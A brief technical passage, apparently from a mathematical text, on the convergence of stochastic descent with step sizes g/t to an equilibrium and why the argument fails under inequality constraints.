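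For exact costs, the estimates are unbiased for trial moves of any size. If the step sizes are g/t with g large enough, the expected value of F is of order 1/t, and the actions converge with probability one to an equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, the one reached may depend on the random draws. The argument does not extend to inequality constraints, because the minimisation problem is then no longer convex and descent may stop at a point that is not an equilibrium.
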